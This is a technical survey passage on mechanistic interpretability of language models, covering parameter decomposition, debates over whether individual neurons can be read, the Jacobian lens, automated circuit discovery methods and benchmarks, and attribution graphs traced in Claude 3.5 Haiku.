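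VPD also separated computations that span several attention heads, which has been difficult with SAEs and transcoders. In one layer, attention to recent tokens depended mainly on one pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys. Their weights were spread over several heads, and removing the pair's contribution greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them.

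In another case, the group asked why the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". A circuit of 14 subcomponents gave the right answer when all other subcomponents were off, but failed completely when the others took adversarial values. The group then studied a larger circuit that could withstand such values. Ablating certain attention outputs in the original model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the larger circuit, the same ablation cut it to 0.021 when the other subcomponents took adversarial values. With them off, the probability stayed at almost 1, so that test alone would have hidden the importance of those attention outputs.

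The whole decomposition is less robust than this case suggests. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps, it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit small amounts of noise in parts that hardly matter. They don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

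To test whether the parts are useful, they edited one by hand. They took a subcomponent that responds to the beginning of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its writing direction so that the model would produce ":o". The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They had also picked this task because only a few subcomponents seemed to handle emoticons.

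The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the paper's approach, VPD, as "more-or-less ready" for use on models that people care about. A comment on the paper points out that VPD would likely have trouble separating circuits that are all active at every token.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since tried parameter decomposition on larger models. Their method learns features and weight components together, so that each component is active exactly when its matching feature is. It checks the reconstruction at the output of the decomposed matrix, whereas VPD checks the model's final output. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B.

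To test whether the components had clear meanings, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the model succeeded 62% of the time with their components, but only 20% of the time with VPD's, no better than guessing. In GPT-2 small, their method also found components for several steps of the name circuit, including the detection of repeated names. But they left out VPD's requirement that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, because it gave mixed or negative results in their tests. They showed that parameter decomposition can find readable parts in a model with 8 billion parameters, but nobody has yet decomposed all the weights of a model that large.

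## Can individual neurons be read directly?

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition are based on the belief that a network's own neurons are too tangled to study. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that this belief comes from misread evidence, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters without training a second network. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

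Much of the dispute that followed depends on what it means to read a neuron. A short description can fit the text a neuron responds to and still be wrong about how the neuron affects the model's output. Even correct descriptions of every neuron may not explain why the model gave a particular answer, because the answer depends on many neurons acting together.

### The car and cat examples again

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, Olah's co-author Cammarata now believes that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs detects a V shape found in both cars and cats. A V shape seems to fit the faces and car fronts better than the legs.

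Cammarata also rejects the circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature there, some later neuron would have to combine those dog neurons in the right proportions to recover it, and he reports that none does. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

He proposes that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new meanings one related step at a time. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a network could have combined unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, so the particular combination in one neuron means little. If a neuron instead gains meanings through related steps, researchers can learn from the combination how the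 network groups things.

The idea is easy to apply too widely, because a person can connect almost any two topics with enough intermediate steps. Observing a neuron during training gives better evidence, since it shows whether the meanings appeared in the proposed order. Cammarata has done this and says the pattern holds in every case he has checked.

He attributes the rest of InceptionV1's messiness to its design. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

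Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features together, the smallest versions should instead have mixed unrelated features the most. The network in the earlier superposition example had no related features to merge, because its three features occurred independently of each other.

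These results are good evidence that an image classifier can do its task without messy neurons, but the retrained networks have different weights, so they can't show what the original neurons were doing. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original design, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They had spread into neighbouring concepts. He also examined neurons in language models directly, because these models must handle a much wider range of patterns than image classifiers.

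### Counting a neuron's jobs

A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activations can have either sign. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g works as a gate. If g = 2 and u = 1.5, the activation is 1.76 × 1.5, or 2.64. If u is −1.5 instead, the activation is −2.64. The neuron adds 2.64w to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts 2.64w in the second, where w is its fixed list of output weights. The positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation are its two poles, which push the residual stream in opposite directions and can respond to different text.

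In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand another 2% to 4% or so. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI project from the same year, GPT-4 described neurons, and about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. These studies used different models, tools and standards, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have changed.

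Counting poles rather than whole neurons also raises the figure. If a neuron responds to ships at one pole and tax law at the other, each pole has one main job, but someone looking at the whole neuron might call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles had one main job, and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles.

The result depends even more on how weak an activation researchers are willing to count. One neuron in the audits responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose its activation is 10 on the *Titanic*, 4 on other voyages and 1 on steam engines. A researcher who counts only activations above half the maximum will find one topic, while one who counts everything above 5% of the maximum will find three. The two might still disagree about whether the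 three topics are one job. A percentile cut-off, such as the top 1% of tokens, would give yet another answer, because some neurons are active much more often than others.

Imperfect tools can make a neuron's activations look less related than they are. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the text before each token. About 97% of the strong activations that Cammarata checked more closely were free of arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He gives the 90% figure as a rough indication and warns against optimising it or relying on it too heavily. He added it back because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without a number.

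### Testing the descriptions

Three weeks after the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The group first tested how many neurons matter for each token. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. The selection changes from token to token, so this does not mean that the group could permanently delete 92.2% of the neurons.

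Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the comparison. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, it would take the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79. By their figures, that would be like training with 18% to 73% less compute. The conversion will be different for a 35-billion-parameter model. An average over ordinary text could also hide greater damage to an ability that such text rarely requires.

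Tigges and colleagues then studied what neurons do in circuits by tracing, for many activations of the same neuron, which earlier neurons caused it to activate and which later ones used its output. They grouped similar patterns into what they call modes. A neuron that responds to Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Two passages about different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both.

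Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. The method covers a neuron's connections as well as the texts that activate it. But the number of modes depends on how finely the method divides the patterns, just as the number of SAE features depends on the size of the dictionary. The group also accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

For the last set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model then predicted from the description alone whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a judge could do well on the Colorado neuron with a description as vague as "places in the western United States". Passages about Utah or Denver would be a harder test of whether the description is precise.

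Researchers tested whether descriptions are accurate enough to replace the neuron. They ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This undid 73% of the increase in loss that perfect predictions of the strong activations would have undone. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and perfect predictions would undo 8 of them, the simulated activations would undo about 5.8.

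Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the best test of whether a description is causally right, because a vague description would put activations in the wrong places and do further harm. It covers only strong activations, but the group found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range, so weak activations may matter little individually. The score also doesn't measure the effect of simulating thousands of neurons together, when the missing 27% of each might add up.

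The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. This confirms that the description includes something the neuron responds to, but not that it includes everything. Text full of references to Colorado could activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than any of the existing text, even if the description left out the neuron's response to tornadoes.

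The choice of text matters for all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers hope interpretability will reveal unexpected problems, which are likely to occur on unusual inputs. The post suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

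### What a neuron writes

All the tests so far start with what activates a neuron. Another approach is to look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A gated neuron always adds a multiple of its output weight vector w, however varied its inputs are.

The difficulty is that w is a list of thousands of numbers, and later layers will transform it before the model chooses a token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text:

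J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each number in h_final changes with each number in h. The researchers average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. They then apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the numbers (norm), turn them into a score for every token (W_U) and convert the scores to probabilities (softmax).

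The averaging captures an activation's usual effect, which may differ from its effect in a particular prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "John" by 4 points per unit in half of the prompts and has no effect in the rest. The average is 2 points per unit, so "John" may rank near the top. The lens doesn't show which of the two groups the current prompt belongs to.

The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the counting progressed. But it assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several tokens to express. Its results are also mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

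Anthropic has since described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the text produce very noisy slopes that spoil the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and learns a weight for each cluster, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes the original lens as limited but useful, for example as a source of hypotheses about why a model behaves strangely.

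Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to read what neurons write. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, so it misses what the two cases have in common.

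This neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w. Applying the lens to w would therefore interpret the opposite of the direction the neuron adds.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't rule out a neuron responding to many unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. The result also depends on the lens to identify the concepts. If a neuron adds information that no single word expresses, such as a token's position in a line, its list of words may be misleading or meaningless.

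Researchers tested their interpretations of individual neurons by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would make it easier to follow a computation through the model, because a researcher could compare what neurons in layers 10 and 20 write. By contrast, SAEs trained on separate layers each have their own dictionary, so someone has to match the features.

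Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. In an invented example, the Colosseum's location could involve separate neurons that write "Italy", "Roman" and "ancient". Such a fact would still be readable even though it is spread across several neurons.

The readings also have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden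 in a model. None of these uses requires a complete account of how the model works, so they are better evidence that the descriptions are informative than that they add up to an explanation.

### From neurons to behaviour

Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce built circuits out of neurons before Cammarata's essay, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In another case, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as finding the city's state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

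These explain behaviour, and the group tested them by intervention, but each covers a narrow task. A circuit of 100 neurons also needs 100 descriptions that fit together. If each description had a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 100 would be right only about 5% of the time. A few mistakes may not matter if several neurons do similar things, so researchers have to test the whole circuit as well as its parts.

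Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons than one grammar task does. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the sparsity test by Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons had to stay on at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold. The other families of dense models, which don't use experts, followed the same pattern to different degrees.

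| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. Still, the figures suggest that each prediction in a larger model involves more neurons but a smaller share of the total. The smaller share may help someone looking for one neuron with a clear meaning, but explaining everything behind a prediction requires interpreting more neurons.

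The study also casts doubt on how sparse the model tested by Tigges and colleagues is. The model has a shared expert that is active at every token, and they kept all of that expert's neurons on. When inneratom-ai included those neurons in the count, the share that stayed on rose from 7.8% to about 18%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, about 12% were enough to meet the same limit on loss.

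Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look clean because the router sends each expert only certain tokens, so the expert's neurons process less varied input. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from sorting the tokens. The study hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. A planned follow-up will test Cammarata's 90% figure by labelling neurons.

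Other researchers doubt that readable neurons would change much. MIT Technology Review, as *Media Monitor* summarises it, reported three reactions to the essay:

- Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
- Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.
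- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles that seem to have one main job. ARC wants explanations that start from the weights, and by that standard it has not yet explained even its 432-parameter network. Labeling most of a large model's neurons would be only a small step toward such an explanation.

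The experiments by Tigges and colleagues, which appeared after Potts's comment, provide some evidence rather than just a hunch, at least for one model, but they don't answer the objection that the hard problems remain. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Where superposition may remain

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Finding neurons that each respond to a single feature also doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model.

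Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a transformer close to its full capacity uses superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Superposition is much more useful in the stream because the stream is far smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 numbers at each position, while almost 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) read from it and write to it. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much crosstalk, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. As further evidence, VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks of a small model than there were neurons. Linsefors presents the whole view as a current belief.

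If this is right, researchers may be able to read individual neurons and still have trouble reading the connections between them. Crosstalk can make two unrelated neurons look connected. If one neuron writes in a direction that overlaps with the direction another reads from, the weights imply a connection, even though the two may never be active on the same text.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied such connections in a one-layer transformer, defining them as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their paper, published two months before Cammarata's essay, still treats neurons as polysemantic and divides them into features first. But the problem doesn't depend on that choice, because any readable parts that communicate through a narrow stream can have misleading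 connections. Observing which parts are active together helps rule some of these out. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team had earlier found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

Describing every neuron would also leave out attention heads, which move information between positions. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect one tool to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable. He suggests using parameter decomposition on attention and a separate method on the residual stream to find features with several dimensions.

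## How are circuits traced in large language models?

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, patching one group of attention heads after another. Repeating this for every behaviour of a large model would take far too long, so researchers have automated the search. They have also moved from searching for circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks to searching for circuits of features.

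### Testing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). One of their test cases is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The researcher supplies many such prompts, along with a matching set that lacks the behaviour. Here the matching prompts use a first year ending in 01, so the model has no reason to avoid any particular ending. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

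1. Choose a component and one of the connections into it.
2. Replace what the connection carries with its value on the matching prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the whole model's, using KL divergence.
4. If this replacement raised the divergence by less than a threshold, cut the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the component's other connections, then move on to earlier components.

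Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.020. A cut that raises the divergence to 0.023 is kept because the increase is below the threshold, while a cut that raises it to 0.050 is undone. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

On the prompts about years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the 68 included every type of component in the published circuit. The result depends on the settings, though. On two tiny transformers that run a known program, ACDC did badly when it used activations from other inputs, but recovered one circuit perfectly when it used zeros. The order of the tests can also matter, because if either of two connections is enough for a behaviour, ACDC cuts the one it tests first and keeps the other.

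ACDC automates only the search. Someone still has to choose the behaviour, write the prompts and work out what each surviving component does. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), that last step still depends largely on people.

### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

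effect ≈ (a_other − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is an activation on the original prompt, a_other is its value on the matching prompt, and m is the measure of behaviour, such as a logit difference. The last factor is the gradient, which is how fast m changes when a changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust each weight, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to connections. Its method, edge attribution patching, needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, and on average it recovered known circuits better than the earlier automated methods.

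The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from a to a_other. But if m = a² and patching changes a from 1 to 3, the slope, 2a, rises from 2 to 6.

| Method | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 3² − 1² | 8 |
| Attribution patching | 2 × the slope at 1, which is 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients with four points | 2 × the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 7 |

Integrated gradients measure the slope at several points between the two values and use the average. More points give a better estimate but take longer. The improvement over attribution patching is greatest where the curve starts out flat. If m = ReLU(a) and a goes from −1 to 4, the true effect is 4, but the slope at −1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates zero effect. Integrated gradients with four evenly spaced points, starting at −1, give 3.75.

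Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the rest of the network responding non-linearly to a neuron's output, rather than from the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network differed from the neuron's own by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone made the estimates worse.

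Zhang and Wang instead add a term for how fast the slope changes, measured through the whole network. In the a² example, the slope changes at a rate of 2, so the correction is ½ × 2² × 2 = 4, and the estimate becomes exactly 8. Dividing the correction by the first estimate gives a warning score, here 4/4 = 1, which means the first estimate's error may be as large as the estimate itself. The correction takes one extra backward pass, and a version that applies it in five steps cut the error by up to 82% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. They say integrated gradients need about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

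### How the search methods rank

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares these methods on four models and four kinds of task: picking the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. One of its two scores measures how far the faithfulness score F is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so a perfect method would score 0.

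| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
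| Same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The version that moves gradually from one prompt's inputs to the other's did best on average across both of the benchmark's scores. Methods that choose whole components do poorly, because choosing a component includes all its outgoing connections, even the irrelevant ones.

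Exact patching also did badly on Qwen-2.5, which is more surprising because attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they had to run exact patching on fewer prompts, and because it measures the effect of changing each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Exact patching also did worse than random choice on a model with a circuit that the researchers had built in.

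A score near 0 doesn't mean that a tiny circuit explains the behaviour, because the average gives equal weight to equal ranges of size, and circuits with more than half of the model's connections therefore account for half of the score. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, circuit discovery has also been largely limited to a few standard tasks because well-matched pairs of prompts are hard to write.

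*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used the same benchmark, where entries improved on these results mostly by refining existing methods. One team averaged the scores of four methods. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this raised the benchmark's other score, which also counts performance above the whole model's, from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded connections that seemed to help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others, and changed how it selected from the rest. Its circuits matched the model very closely on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 their distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs.

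Another approach is to score sets of components. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the backup heads can hide the importance of the main ones. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they held various later components at their normal values during each test, so that these could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches randomly drawn sets of heads and gradually favours heads from the sets with the largest effects. Across five tasks and three models, removing the circuits it found damaged the intended task more, relative to other tasks, than removing circuits found by attribution methods.

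### From components to features

Even a perfect ranking of attention heads and MLP blocks would leave much unexplained, because each one does many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the model's output. A person could often recognise what these features represented, such as a plural noun.

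The connections between features remained hard to interpret. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that an SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Suppose features A and B, each 0 when off and 1 when on, both feed a neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1). Turning A on has no effect when B is off, but raises the neuron's activation by 1 when B is on, so no single number describes A's effect on the neuron. A real MLP block has thousands of neurons like this.

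A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the whole MLP block. It is built like an SAE, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature therefore reads one direction and writes another. If an early feature writes (2, 1) and a later one reads (1, −1), the strength of the direct connection between them is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, whatever the prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, points out that this holds only for paths through MLP blocks. Once attention moves information between positions, the connections depend on the prompt.

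Anthropic extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The imitation of the block in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} f₁ + D_{2→ℓ} f₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} f_ℓ

where f₁ is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and D_{1→ℓ} is the decoder that takes them to layer ℓ. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, chose this design because models often repeat the same signal in layer after layer. When their model had to complete an analogy with the country that Copenhagen is in, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version represented them all with features in the first layer. In another comparison, of two graphs for one analogy about capitals, it shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

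Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths, which are easier to read but may not be the ones the model uses. Ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

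In another part of MIB, researchers have to locate a chosen variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. SAE features were no better units for this task than the raw dimensions of a layer's activations.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model produces one token on one prompt. They worked with a small 18-layer research model and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and their effects on each other and on the output. They build it as follows:

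1. **Replace the MLP blocks.** The transcoder's features stand in for the neurons, giving a replacement model. The attention heads stay.
2. **Add the errors.** At each layer and token, the transcoder's output differs from the real block's. An error node supplies exactly this difference. Nothing in the graph explains where an error node's value comes from.
3. **Freeze attention.** Each head keeps the attention shares that it had in the original model on this prompt. The rescaling steps also keep their original values.
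4. **Calculate the connections.** With these values fixed, every direct effect between features is a simple multiplication.
5. **Prune the graph.** An algorithm removes the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. **Group the features.** Researchers label the remaining features and combine those with similar roles into supernodes.

The strength of a connection from a source s to a target t is

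A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If a "capital" feature contributes 0.8 and an error node −0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.0, apart from any constant. Every feature's input splits up exactly in this way.

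Because of the error nodes, this model gives the same output as the original on the chosen prompt. The outputs would match even if the transcoder were very bad and the error nodes very large, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Evidence for the graph has to come from how much of the influence flows through features and whether the graph's predictions hold in the original model.

Pruning depends on indirect influence as well as direct connections. The algorithm takes the size of each connection, ignoring its sign, and rescales the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its connections, so two steps of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.2. Adding up all the paths of every length gives

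B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is the table of rescaled connections and I is the identity matrix. The entries of B for the output tokens show how much each node matters.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The usual pruning settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, they left 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features still in the graph. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87, and keeping 27 lowered it to 0.58.

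Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for all their cases. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so a person can reasonably combine the three features. The differences between them might matter for another prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

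*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could do this by first working out the state or by using a memorised link between the two cities.

The graph contains two kinds of route from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Both sets of features then activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". Other connections run from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through the "Texas" features.

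To test the longer route, the researchers pushed the activations of groups of features below zero in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital.

They then took "California" features from a second prompt, which had Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but its direct link to Austin was not strong enough to prevent this. This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose the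 strength of the new features. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

Another case involved planning. Asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing or replacing them at that point changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

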